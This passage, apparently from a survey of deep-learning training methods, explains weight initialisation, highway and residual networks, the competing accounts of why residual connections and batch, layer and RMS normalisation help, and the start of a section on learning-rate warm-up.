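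This analysis treats the activation function as a straight line, which is reasonable for tanh near 0 but not for the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Four researchers at Microsoft, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, redid the calculation. Since half of the values are negative on average, ReLU halves the mean square of the signal, and the weights need a variance of $2/n$ to make up for it. For layers of equal width, the three rules compare as follows:

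| Initialisation | Weight variance | Left after 50 linear layers | Left after 50 ReLU layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older practice | $1/(3n)$ | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| Glorot and Bengio | $1/n$ | 1 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| He and colleagues | $2/n$ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1 |

A factor of 2 matters little in a shallow network. Both of the newer rules worked for a ReLU network with 22 layers and led to almost the same accuracy. With 30 layers, Glorot and Bengio's rule makes the gradient about 33,000 times too small. Training stalled completely with that rule but still worked with He and colleagues' rule. Even then, the 30-layer network was less accurate than one with 14 layers, so good initialisation made it possible to train the extra layers but did not make them useful.

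*Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot et al., 2011) had already reported that deep ReLU networks could reach their best performance without pre-training when they had enough labelled data. *All you need is a good init* (Mishkin and Matas, 2015) set the scale of the weights by measuring each layer's output instead of calculating the scale in advance. The method starts with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths, and then goes through the layers in order, rescaling each one until its output has a variance of 1. Very deep networks initialised this way trained at least as quickly as those using more complicated schemes.

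All these rules apply only at the start of training. Glorot and Bengio pointed out that once training has begun, the weights are not independent of the signals, so the simple variance calculation no longer holds.

### Highway networks

A network can instead have a structure that lets signals through throughout training. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, took the gates of the LSTM and applied them to layers instead of time steps. A layer that would ordinarily compute $H(x)$ now computes

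$$y = T(x) \odot H(x) + (1 - T(x)) \odot x$$

where the transform gate $T(x)$ is a sigmoid with its own weights. When the gate is near 0, the layer copies its input, and its Jacobian is close to the identity matrix $I$, which leaves a gradient unchanged. When the gate is near 1, it behaves like an ordinary layer.

Highway networks gave their transform gates a negative initial bias so that the network would start out mostly copying its input, following the advice of Gers and colleagues on LSTM gates. The best 50-layer networks started with biases of −2 on one dataset and −4 on another. With these biases, the direct path keeps about 0.2% and 40% of the gradient, respectively, across the whole network.

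Srivastava and colleagues compared plain and Highway networks with 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They gave both types about the same number of weights and tried 40 random combinations of settings for each. The plain networks did well with 10 layers but much worse as depth increased, even with the initialisation of He and colleagues. The Highway networks did not get worse with depth, and with 100 layers they reached about the same training loss as the 10-layer plain network. A 900-layer Highway network was still training when they published, but had shown no sign of difficulty.

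After training, the networks still relied heavily on their gates, which passed most values unchanged through many layers. Which gates opened depended strongly on the image. On MNIST, most of the changes to these values happened in roughly the first 10 of the 50 layers. Srivastava and colleagues had therefore shown that very deep networks could be trained, but not yet that the extra depth was useful.

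### ResNet and the degradation problem

Seven months later, the Microsoft team published a simpler design without gates. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues added the input of every two or three layers to their output:

$$y = x + F(x)$$

Here $F$ is the branch, the group of layers that the connection skips. The branch only has to learn the difference between its input and the desired output, called the residual, which gave ResNet its name. If a block works best by passing its input through unchanged, training only has to push the branch's weights towards zero, whereas a plain block would have to learn to copy its input through several nonlinear layers. The connection has no weights and adds almost no computation.

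The case for this design rests on a comparison of plain convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small grids of weights across them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a plain network with 56 layers had a higher error than one with 20. The deeper network also had a higher error on its training data, so overfitting doesn't explain the difference. A 56-layer network could match the 20-layer one by copying its layers and having the other 36 pass their input on unchanged, but gradient descent failed to find this solution or any as good. Kaiming He and colleagues called this the degradation problem.

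They repeated the comparison on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives the percentage of validation images that each network classified wrongly:

| Layers | Plain network | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, the residual connections sped up training but made almost no difference to the final accuracy. Increasing the depth to 34 layers made the plain network less accurate and the residual network clearly more accurate. The plain and residual networks had the same number of weights at each depth, so extra capacity can't explain the difference.

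On ImageNet, accuracy continued to improve up to 152 layers. The correct label was not among the 152-layer network's five best guesses for 4.49% of validation images. A combination of six ResNets won the 2015 ImageNet competition with an error of 3.57% on the test set by the same measure. The 152-layer network was eight times as deep as VGG-19, a leading network of the previous year, but needed less computation. Even a 1,202-layer ResNet could be trained on CIFAR-10, reaching a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for the best 110-layer network. He and colleagues attributed the higher test error to overfitting.

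"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" argues that vanishing gradients probably did not hold back the plain networks, which had no residual connections. All of the networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples and so kept the forward signal from dying out. A check showed that the gradients had not vanished either. Training for three times as long did not remove the problem. The paper suggests that deep plain networks may improve exponentially slowly during training, but it leaves the cause to future work.

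Residual connections are the most famous cure for vanishing gradients, but their inventors first demonstrated them on networks that they said did not have this problem. Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand (2025) later noted in *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think* that batch normalisation combined with nonlinear layers can make gradients explode at the start of training, which is a different failure from vanishing.

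### How the gradient gets through

Residual connections protect against vanishing gradients. If $J$ is the Jacobian of a block's layers without the skip connection, a plain network multiplies the gradient by $J$ at each block, whereas a residual network multiplies it by $I + J$. For example, if $J$ is the number 0.1, 50 plain blocks multiply the gradient by $10^{-50}$, whereas 50 residual blocks multiply it by $1.1^{50}$, or about 117.

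So residual connections can make a gradient explode. The growth is much slower if the branches have random signs and partly cancel. In this example, the gradient's mean square would then grow by only about 64%. Still, very deep residual networks usually need normalisation or branches that start close to zero.

The same team extended the analysis in a follow-up, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*. In the original ResNet, a ReLU came after each addition, so the main path was not entirely free of obstacles. If nothing but addition happens on that path, the output $x_L$ of the last block is the output $x_l$ of any earlier block plus the sum of all the branches in between, and the gradient splits into two parts:

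$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_l} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_L}\left(I + \frac{\partial}{\partial x_l}\sum_{i=l}^{L-1}F_i(x_i)\right)$$

One part of the gradient comes straight from the top of the network without passing through any weights. The other part can cancel it only by being close to its exact opposite, which is unlikely for all the examples in a batch. Kaiming He and colleagues therefore removed the ReLU from the main path and, within each branch, put batch normalisation and ReLU before the weights instead of after. A 1,001-layer network of this type reached a test error of 4.62% on CIFAR-10. They also trained a 200-layer network on ImageNet, where the original design had begun to overfit at that depth.

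They also tested what happens when something does obstruct the main path. These are the test errors of 110-layer networks, which have 54 blocks, on CIFAR-10:

| Main path | Branch | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 6.61% |
| Multiplied by 0.5 | Multiplied by 0.5 | 12.35% |
| Multiplied by $1-g$ | Multiplied by $g$ | 8.70% |
| Multiplied by $1-g$ | Unchanged | 6.91% |
| Learned linear map | Unchanged | 12.22% |
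| Removed | Unchanged | Above 20% |

Here $g$ is a learned gate like the one in a Highway network, and both gated results use an initial bias of −6. The second result is expected, because halving the signal 54 times leaves less than $10^{-16}$ of it. The result for the learned linear map is more informative. The map could have learned to copy its input exactly, yet the training error was higher, so the problem must be in the training and not in what the network can represent.

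The conclusion about gates is less certain. With a bias of −6, a gate that multiplies both paths initially shrinks the branch to 0.25% of its output, so the poor result may come from the suppressed branch rather than the gated main path. Srivastava, writing as flukeskywalker, argued in *Weighted Skip Connections are Not Harmful for Deep Nets* that design mistakes in the experiments led to wrong conclusions about gated connections, and published code for repeating the comparison.

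Weakening the main path can sometimes improve what a network learns. *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning* (2026) describes image models that learn without labels, in which the weight on the main path falls steadily from one layer to the next. In a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, this raised the accuracy of a simple classifier on the learned features from 67.8% to 72.7%. The paper's explanation is that a full-strength path carries information from the early layers into the later ones, where it interferes with more abstract features. But the model was a Transformer with only 12 blocks, where a weaker path reduces the gradient far less than in a network with 54.

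### Three explanations of why residual connections help

If vanishing gradients were not the problem in the plain networks, residual connections must help in some other way. Veit, Wilber and Belongie proposed in 2016 that a ResNet behaves like an ensemble, many networks whose outputs are combined. The gradient can go through or around the branch in each block, so a network with 54 blocks has $2^{54}$ routes, or about 18 quadrillion. Most of these pass through about half of the branches. But if each branch multiplies the gradient by 0.1, a route through 27 of them contributes almost nothing, and most of the gradient comes from routes through about five. In a real 110-layer ResNet, Veit and colleagues found that most of the gradient came from routes between 10 and 34 layers long. On this view, residual connections help by providing short routes for the gradient rather than by making long ones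 trainable.

Veit and colleagues also deleted single layers from trained networks. This ruined a plain network but hardly affected a ResNet, as one would expect if most routes avoid any given layer. Yet the routes share their weights and train together, unlike the members of a normal ensemble. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) suggested another explanation for the deletion result, that successive layers repeatedly refine the same features instead of computing new ones, so losing one round of refinement should do little damage. In 2025, Dherin and Munn's *On residual network depth* still described the ensemble view as a popular intuition and the reason for depth's effectiveness as an open question.

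The ensemble view also doesn't explain why the plain networks failed. It explains how a ResNet avoids vanishing gradients, but He and colleagues had found that the gradients in those plain networks were a healthy size.

Balduzzi and colleagues argued in 2017 that a gradient can have a normal size and still be useless. They found that in a deep plain ReLU network, two almost identical inputs can have completely different gradients, as if each gradient were random noise. They called these gradients shattered. The correlation between the gradients roughly halves with every layer, so after 50 layers it is practically zero. The step that helps with one example is then almost unrelated to the step that would help with a similar one, and averaging over a batch mostly cancels the gradients out. In a ResNet with batch normalisation, the correlation falls much more slowly.

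Shattered gradients fit the degradation experiment best of the three explanations, because measuring a gradient's size would not reveal shattering. If this explanation is correct, a plain network should train well when its gradients don't shatter. Balduzzi and colleagues chose initial weights that made pairs of ReLUs cancel each other's nonlinearity, so the whole network started out linear. This let them train very deep plain networks, but according to Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand, the problem returns as training moves the network away from linearity. In earlier work, Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand eliminated exploding and shattered gradients in plain networks by raising the learning rate gradually or rescaling each layer's gradient, but the networks still performed clearly worse than ResNets. Shattering therefore seems to be only part of the explanation.

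The third explanation is that residual connections make the loss surface smoother. In 2018, Li and colleagues plotted how the loss changed as they moved the weights of trained networks in two random directions, scaled to match the size of the weights. The surface around a 56-layer plain network was chaotic, with steep walls and many dips, while the surface around the same network with residual connections was a smooth bowl. A plain 20-layer network also had a fairly smooth surface, which is consistent with degradation appearing at greater depths.

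The pictures show only two directions out of hundreds of thousands or more, and only around the point where training ended. A rough surface is also closer to a description of the difficulty than a cause of it. On a rough surface, the gradient changes abruptly when the weights change, much as a shattered gradient changes abruptly when the input changes. This doesn't explain why depth has this effect.

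Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand argue that all such accounts are incomplete because they assume that residual connections only make training easier. A ResNet can't in general be rewritten as a plain network of the same width and depth, so the two designs can represent different sets of functions. To separate the effect of this difference from ease of training, they took trained networks and gradually turned some of the ReLUs into linear functions. In one version, they converted individual channels, which left both short and long nonlinear routes, as in a ResNet. In the other, they converted whole layers, so every route had the same length. The networks with mixed routes were consistently more accurate. However, converting individual channels also allows much finer adjustments than converting whole layers, which may account for some of the advantage.

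Residual connections may matter even more for Transformers than for the image networks that popularised them. Ji et al. (2025), in *Always Skip Attention*, point out that convolutional networks can perform well without residual connections, whereas attention depends on them. They attribute this to attention being ill-conditioned, meaning that it shrinks some directions of its input far more than others. If they are right, residual connections mainly removed a weakness of attention rather than giving Transformers an advantage over other architectures.

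### Ten thousand layers without residual connections

In 2018, Xiao and colleagues trained a plain convolutional network with 10,000 layers using initialisation alone, showing that neither residual connections nor normalisation is strictly necessary for extreme depth.

Keeping the average variance constant was not enough for this. A product of many random matrices can preserve the average size of signals while greatly stretching a few directions and shrinking the rest, so that different inputs become almost the same. Xiao and colleagues used orthogonal weights, which scale every direction equally, and kept the signals in the range where tanh is nearly linear. The singular values of the entire network's Jacobian were then all close to 1, a condition known as dynamical isometry.

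Xiao and colleagues' network gained little from its depth. A stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer, so a network benefits from depth only through its nonlinearities. Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand note that this network was practically linear at the start and was trained in such small steps that it stayed mostly linear, which drastically limited what it could learn. Later researchers controlled the amount of nonlinearity more carefully, and their networks could learn more. But even the best of these plain networks, with 101 layers and a computationally intensive optimiser, was more than one percentage point less accurate on ImageNet than a comparable ResNet.

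### Who invented residual learning?

In *Who invented deep residual learning?*, Schmidhuber (2025) says that the ResNet paper had become the most cited scientific article of the 21st century by 2025, but argues that the credit belongs to a longer line of work, much of it from his own group. In his account, Hochreiter's 1991 linear unit, which feeds into itself with weight 1, was a residual connection across time. The 1997 LSTM built on it, and the forget gate later made the connection adjustable. Highway networks applied the gated version to layers in May 2015, and the ResNet of December 2015 was a Highway network with its gates always open.

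Some of this is hard to dispute. Srivastava and colleagues wrote in their 2015 paper that the LSTM had inspired their design. The ResNet paper calls Highway networks "concurrent" work, although they were published seven months earlier. It also cites the Highway paper for the observation that plain networks get worse with depth.

Kaiming He and colleagues distinguished ResNets from Highway networks because a ResNet's shortcut connections have no weights and never close, while a Highway gate can shut off the direct path. They also noted that nobody had shown Highway networks becoming more accurate at depths beyond 100 layers. The description of a ResNet as a Highway network with "open gates" fits only the more general formula in the Highway paper, which has separate gates for the two paths. In the Highway networks used in the 2015 experiments, the two gates always added up to 1, so they could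 never both be fully open.

Others have questioned where the history of residual connections should begin. Lang and Witbrock trained a network with shortcuts between layers in 1988. Schmidhuber excludes it on the grounds that a residual connection must have a weight of 1, or at least start close to 1, to keep the gradient from vanishing or exploding. In a Hacker News discussion, *Who invented deep residual learning?* (2025), the writer Gwern doubted this distinction after reading the 1988 paper. Another commenter argued that credit often goes to whoever shows why an idea matters rather than whoever has it first.

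A weight of exactly 1 is a sensible dividing line, since the 2016 experiments showed how much harm other weights can do over 54 blocks. By that standard, the idea of an unweighted path goes back to Hochreiter, and Srivastava and colleagues were the first in this line of work to use it to train networks with 100 layers. Kaiming He and colleagues removed the gates, identified the degradation problem and showed that accuracy could keep improving as depth increased to 152 layers, which persuaded the rest of the field to adopt residual connections.

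## What does normalisation do, and did its first explanation survive?

Careful initialisation gives signals the right size only at the start of training, while normalisation corrects their size at every step. Normalisation clearly speeds up training, but evidence has gone against the original explanation for this, and none of the later ones covers every architecture.

### Three formulas

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, rescaled each unit's values across a batch of examples. If a unit takes the values $x_1, \dots, x_m$ for the $m$ examples, batch normalisation computes

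$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2, \qquad y_i = \gamma\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so it can restore the original mean and spread if that helps. Suppose a unit's values for four examples are (1, 2, 3, 6). Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{(4+1+0+9)/4} = 1.87$, so with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ they become about (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60).

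Backpropagation has to go through $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as well. Otherwise, gradient descent might raise a unit's bias to lower the loss, but subtracting the mean would cancel the change. The bias would then grow indefinitely while the loss stayed the same. After training, the network replaces the batch's mean and variance with fixed values estimated from the training data, so a prediction doesn't depend on which other examples are in the batch.

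*Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) applied the same formula across the units of a layer, separately for each example. In that case, (1, 2, 3, 6) would be the values of four units for one example.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, simplified this further. Their method, RMSNorm, doesn't subtract the mean:

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

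Here $n$ is the number of units. The root mean square of (1, 2, 3, 6) is 3.54, so RMSNorm's output is (0.28, 0.57, 0.85, 1.70). Multiplying all four inputs by ten changes neither RMSNorm's output nor layer normalisation's, while adding ten to each input changes only RMSNorm's output. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) includes a proof that RMSNorm's outputs always lie on an ellipsoid around the origin whose shape depends only on $\gamma$.

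Zhang and Sennrich suspected that layer normalisation works because it ignores the scale of its inputs, and that centring them is unnecessary. They tested this on several tasks, including English–German translation with a GRU-based network. The scores below are BLEU, a measure of translation quality for which higher is better:

| Normalisation | BLEU, 2014 test set | Time per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
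| None | 21.7 | 399 seconds |
| Layer normalisation | 22.6 | 665 seconds |
| RMSNorm | 22.4 | 501 seconds |

Across all their models, RMSNorm performed about as well as layer normalisation and cut the running time by 7% to 64%.

### Why sequence models normalise within each example

Batch normalisation suits images better than text. In a recurrent network, the typical size of the signals changes from step to step, so each step needs its own mean and variance. If a test sentence is longer than any training sentence, its last steps have no stored mean or variance. Very small batches are also a problem. In a fully connected layer with a batch of one, the mean equals the value itself, so the normalised value is always 0.

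Batch normalisation also makes an example's output depend on the other examples in the batch. Brock, De and colleagues (2021) point out in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, which introduced adaptive clipping, that this can let a network do well on its training task by using information it shouldn't have. A language model, for instance, could get information about the words it has to predict if the normalisation statistics included later positions.

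Layer normalisation avoids these problems. Ba and colleagues also expected it to help with the gradient, because signals in an ordinary recurrent network tend to grow or shrink at every step and rescaling stops this. *Streaming Normalization* (2016) reports that two groups got batch normalisation to work between time steps by keeping separate statistics for each step, and that layer normalisation did poorly in convolutional networks. Image models therefore mostly kept batch normalisation, and language models adopted layer normalisation.

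Ba and colleagues tested layer normalisation mainly on recurrent networks, a year before the Transformer appeared. Like clipping, the method was available for recurrent networks, so a lack of it does not explain why they fell behind.

### The speed-up of 2015

Ioffe and Szegedy added batch normalisation to Inception, an image classifier, and counted how many training steps it took to reach 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet:

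| Network | Initial learning rate | Steps to 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalisation only | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With batch normalisation and other changes | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| The same, with a higher learning rate | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The paper's headline figure, 14 times fewer steps, comes from the third row. Batch normalisation alone made training 2.3 times faster. To get the rest of the speedup, Ioffe and Szegedy made other changes, including raising the learning rate fivefold, removing dropout, weakening the penalty on large weights and lowering the learning rate sooner. Some of these changes were possible only because of normalisation. At the higher learning rate, the original Inception's weights grew beyond what the computer could represent.

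Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch normalisation works by reducing internal covariate shift, their term for the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs as training updates the layers below. When the distribution changes, the layer has to adapt again. The change can also push sigmoid units onto the flat parts of their curve, where the gradient vanishes.

As evidence, they tracked the inputs to a typical sigmoid unit in a small network that classified handwritten digits. With batch normalisation, the inputs drifted much less and the network trained faster. This shows that stability and speed went together, but not that one caused the other. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) notes that nobody had rigorously shown that the shift was the reason.

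### Putting the shift back

In 2017, the researcher Ali Rahimi used batch normalisation as an example of a method that the field relied on without understanding. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the original explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by restoring the shift.

They trained three versions of VGG, a plain convolutional network, on CIFAR-10: one without normalisation, one with batch normalisation, and one with batch normalisation followed by random noise. The noise was applied separately to every unit for every example, and its distribution had a non-zero mean and a variance other than 1, and changed at every training step. This made the inputs to the layers even less stable than in the network without normalisation.

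The noisy network trained almost as fast as the one with ordinary batch normalisation and much faster than the one with none, which suggests that the speed-up does not come from a stable distribution.

The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalised network from training at all, so one could still argue that batch normalisation makes a network tolerate shifts. But the original claim was that it helps by reducing them.

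Perhaps the mean and variance are simply the wrong way to measure the shift. Santurkar and colleagues therefore also measured how much a layer's gradient changes when the layers below it are updated:

$$\text{shift of layer } i = \lVert G_i - G_i' \rVert$$

Here $G_i$ is the layer's gradient before the lower layers are updated and $G_i'$ is its gradient afterwards. By this measure, networks with batch normalisation often had more shift than those without. In a 25-layer linear network without normalisation, $G_i$ and $G_i'$ were almost the same. With normalisation, they were almost uncorrelated, yet the network trained far better.

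### A smoother loss

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation instead makes the loss smoother, so that the loss and its gradient change less abruptly as the weights change. A gradient that stays accurate over a longer distance allows larger steps. Early in training, along the direction of a step, the gradient changed nearly 100 times less in the normalised VGG network than in the unnormalised one.

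Part of the reason is visible in the backward pass. If $g_i$ is the gradient that arrives at the normalisation layer's output for example $i$, and $\hat x_i$ is the normalised value, the chain rule gives (leaving out $\epsilon$)

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\left(g_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_j g_j - \hat x_i\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_j g_j \hat x_j\right)$$

The two subtracted terms are the parts of the gradient that would shift or stretch all the values together, changes that normalisation would undo. Removing them can only shorten the gradient. The factor $\gamma/\sigma$ shortens it further if $\sigma$ is larger than $\gamma$ but lengthens it if $\sigma$ is smaller. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) therefore limits the smoothing result to certain situations, such as when $\gamma$ is below $\sigma$.

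Santurkar and colleagues' theory is also limited to comparing a network with a copy that is identical except for one added normalisation layer, at a single moment in training and with $\gamma$ and $\beta$ fixed. In *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) pointed out that real networks stack many such layers, which changes the result.

Other kinds of normalisation can also smooth the loss. Santurkar and colleagues tried dividing activations by other measures of their size, such as the average absolute value, and found that training sped up and the loss became smoother by about as much as with batch normalisation. That fits their account, but they didn't test it with anything like the noise experiment. To show that smoothness causes the speed-up, one would need to see whether a normalised network trained slowly when its loss stayed rough.

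### Larger learning rates

In *Understanding Batch Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) traced the benefits of batch normalisation to the higher learning rate it allows. With batch normalisation, their 110-layer ResNet could start at a learning rate of 0.1 and trained in 165 epochs (passes through the data). Without it, they had to lower the rate to 0.0001, and training took about 2,400 epochs and ended with lower accuracy. When they trained the normalised network at 0.0001 too, it did no better than the unnormalised one.

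Without normalisation, too large a step made the values in the network grow from layer to layer until the loss exploded. A single normalisation layer at the end of the network allowed a learning rate of 0.03 and gave about two-thirds of the improvement in accuracy. Wei, Stokes and Schwab (2019), in *Mean-field Analysis of Batch Normalization*, later calculated the largest usable learning rate and also found that batch normalisation raises it by flattening the loss surface.

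Batch normalisation also adjusts the step size automatically. If all the weights into a normalised unit double, normalisation cancels the change in the unit's values, so the loss stays the same but the gradient halves. Because the step is now half as long and the weight vector twice as long, each update rotates the vector by only about a quarter of the angle. The speed of rotation therefore depends on the effective learning rate, $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w$ is the weight vector.

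Since changing the length of $w$ doesn't affect the loss, the gradient is always at right angles to $w$, and every plain gradient step makes $w$ longer. A learning rate that is too high therefore lengthens $w$ quickly, which reduces the effect of later steps. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (Arora, Li and Lyu, 2018) proves that gradient descent with a fixed rate for these weights, say 0.3, approaches a point where the gradient is zero about as fast as the best guarantee for a well-tuned rate.

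### Exploding gradients in plain networks

Ioffe and Szegedy conjectured that batch normalisation would keep the singular values of each layer's Jacobian close to 1, which would preserve the gradient. Yang and colleagues later proved that in wide, fully connected networks without residual connections, batch normalisation instead makes the gradient explode at the start of training, whatever the initial size of the weights and for practically all common activation functions.

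With ReLU, the squared length of the gradient grows by a factor of about 1.47 per layer during the backward pass. ReLU halves the mean square of normalised values with a bell-shaped distribution, from 1 to 0.5. Its outputs are never negative, so they have a positive mean, and only 0.34 of the 0.5 is variance. The next normalisation layer scales this variance back up to 1. In the backward pass, the same scaling multiplies the squared length of the gradient by 1/0.34, and ReLU halves it, which gives the factor of 1.47. After 50 layers, the gradient is about 14,000 times as long.

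Yang and colleagues confirmed in simulations that very deep networks of this kind can't be trained with the usual initialisations. In shallower ones, gradients became similar in size across layers after a single training step. This may be why Kaiming He and colleagues found healthy gradients in their plain networks, which had batch normalisation and at most a few dozen layers.

### Why normalised ResNets can be so deep

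The problem largely disappears in ResNets, where normalisation usually sits inside the branch. *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (De and Smith, 2020) explained why. At the start of training, an unnormalised branch produces an output with the same variance as its input, so each addition doubles the variance on the main path. After 50 blocks, the variance has grown by a factor of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. A normalised branch has an output variance of about 1, so each block adds only about 1 to the variance on the main path.

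By block 50, the main path has a variance of about 50 and the branch contributes only about 2% of the block's output. Deep blocks therefore start out almost copying their input, and the gradient passes through them almost unchanged.

If this is the main benefit, simply shrinking the branches should work as well. De and Smith removed normalisation and put a learned multiplier at the end of each branch, a method they called SkipInit. They measured test accuracy on CIFAR-10:

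| Network | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| No normalisation, multiplier starts at 1 | 93.0% | Failed | Failed |
| No normalisation, block output divided by $\sqrt 2$ | 92.4% | 88.9% | Failed |
| No normalisation, multiplier starts at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |

Dividing by $\sqrt2$ keeps the variance constant, but the branch still contributes half of each block's output. This scaling failed at 1,000 layers, so stable signals in the forward pass are not enough.

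De and Smith disagreed with Bjorck and colleagues about the learning rate, finding that higher rates helped only with large batches. With small batches, gradient noise keeps the best learning rate well below the largest stable one. In their 16-layer networks, the best small-batch rate was similar with and without normalisation, but the normalised networks were still more accurate. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network with SkipInit was about as accurate as one with batch normalisation at a batch size of 256 (74.9% against 75.0%), but less accurate at 4,096 (70.8% against 74.9%).

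Branch size probably explains the difference between the two findings. When Bjorck and colleagues removed normalisation from a 110-layer network, they also removed what kept its branches small, and the network needed a learning rate of just 0.0001. De and Smith's 100-layer network, also without normalisation, trained best at a learning rate of 0.25 once its branches started at zero.

### Image networks without normalisation

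Brock and colleagues tried to replace each benefit of batch normalisation separately. They multiplied the branches by a small constant, typically 0.2, and standardised the weights to stop ReLU-like functions from shifting the mean. They also used dropout and randomly skipped whole branches during training to reduce overfitting, as batch noise does.

An earlier version of these networks had matched batch-normalised ResNets at a batch size of 1,024 but fell behind at 4,096. Ordinary gradient clipping helped, but the result was extremely sensitive to the threshold. Adaptive clipping, which limits each unit's gradient relative to its weights, let the networks train stably at 4,096 and match or exceed the accuracy of batch-normalised ResNets.

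Their largest model reached 86.5% on ImageNet, a record at the time for training without extra data. A smaller one matched EfficientNet-B7, a leading batch-normalised network, and trained up to 8.7 times faster. These models also had a redesigned architecture, so the speedup may not come only from removing normalisation. But they show that an image network can reach top accuracy without it. They also needed clipping at large batch sizes, which fits De and Smith's finding that the higher learning rates normalisation allows matter at those sizes.

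### How normalisation can cause loss spikes

Normalisation can also destabilise training when combined with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step to limit overfitting. Shrinking the weights before a normalisation layer doesn't change the output, so the loss doesn't counteract the shrinkage. But the curvature of the loss with respect to these weights is proportional to $1/\lVert w\rVert^2$, so halving the weights quadruples the curvature.

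Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2. Suppose the learning rate is 0.001, the weights have length 10 and the curvature is 200. The product is 0.2, which is below the limit. If weight decay shrinks the weights to a length of 3.2, the curvature rises to about 2,000 and the product rises to about 2.

In *Weight-norm Criticality*, Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) found such spikes in a ResNet-50 and in small networks trained on handwritten digits with batch or layer normalisation. The small networks without normalisation had none at the same settings. In a Transformer with 187 million parameters, stronger weight decay also caused more spikes, even with the gradient's norm clipped at 1. Turning off weight decay in the feed-forward layers made the spikes rarer and lowered the loss.

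The evidence for Transformers is weaker because Li and colleagues tested weight decay strengths of 0, 0.5 and 1, but not 0.1, a common choice for large language models. The theory also assumes that a network is insensitive to the scale of its weights, which is not fully true of a Transformer.

Large steps can cause a delayed loss spike even without weight decay. *A Mechanism Study of Delayed Loss Spikes in Batch-Normalized Linear Models* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear regression with batch normalisation. As the predictions improve, the learned scale $\gamma$ can grow, which makes the weight vector turn further with each step. If the learning rate is high enough, the weights overshoot after a long period of steady progress. The overshoot lengthens the weight vector, which lowers the effective learning rate and ends the instability. Gao and colleagues present this as one possible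 mechanism, not a general explanation of loss spikes.

### Which explanation fits which network

Reduced internal covariate shift doesn't explain the speed-up in the networks where Santurkar and colleagues tested it, and nobody has shown that it does elsewhere. The smoothing explanation fits the VGG networks well, but it can't hold for all plain networks, because stacking enough normalisation layers makes gradients explode. For deep ResNets, De and Smith's explanation has the best support, because directly shrinking the residual branches restored most of the benefit. Normalisation also allows higher learning rates, but these matter mainly for large batches.

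Transformers can't benefit from batch noise, since they normalise each position separately. Automatic step-size adjustment also applies only partly. Ba and colleagues noted that it requires normalising after the multiplication by the weights, but many Transformers normalise the input to each part instead. RMSNorm's success suggests that controlling the scale of the signals matters most.

De and Smith argued that their account extends to Transformers with normalisation inside the branch. It does not cover the original 2017 Transformer, which normalised the main path after each addition. When they put normalisation on the main path of image models, very deep networks failed to train.

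## Why is the learning rate raised slowly and later lowered?

The original Transformer had residual connections and layer normalisation, but it still failed to train unless the learning rate started near zero. Its schedule raised the rate over the first few thousand steps, a phase known as warm-up, and then lowered it for the rest of training. Most large language models are still trained with some version of this schedule. Training starts with small steps because the loss may curve too sharply for large ones, and returns to small steps later because large ones keep the weights from settling.

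### Why one fixed rate is not enough

Suppose the loss depends on a single weight $x$ as $ax^2/2$, so the curvature is $a$ and the minimum is at 0. Each step of gradient descent multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta a$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\eta a$ is above 2, the weight overshoots the minimum by more with each step. The curvature of a network's loss changes during training, so the highest safe rate at the start may be far below the rate that works later.

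Near the end, the problem is noise in the gradient, which keeps the weight jumping around even at the minimum. If the noise has variance $s^2$, the extra loss from this jumping settles at

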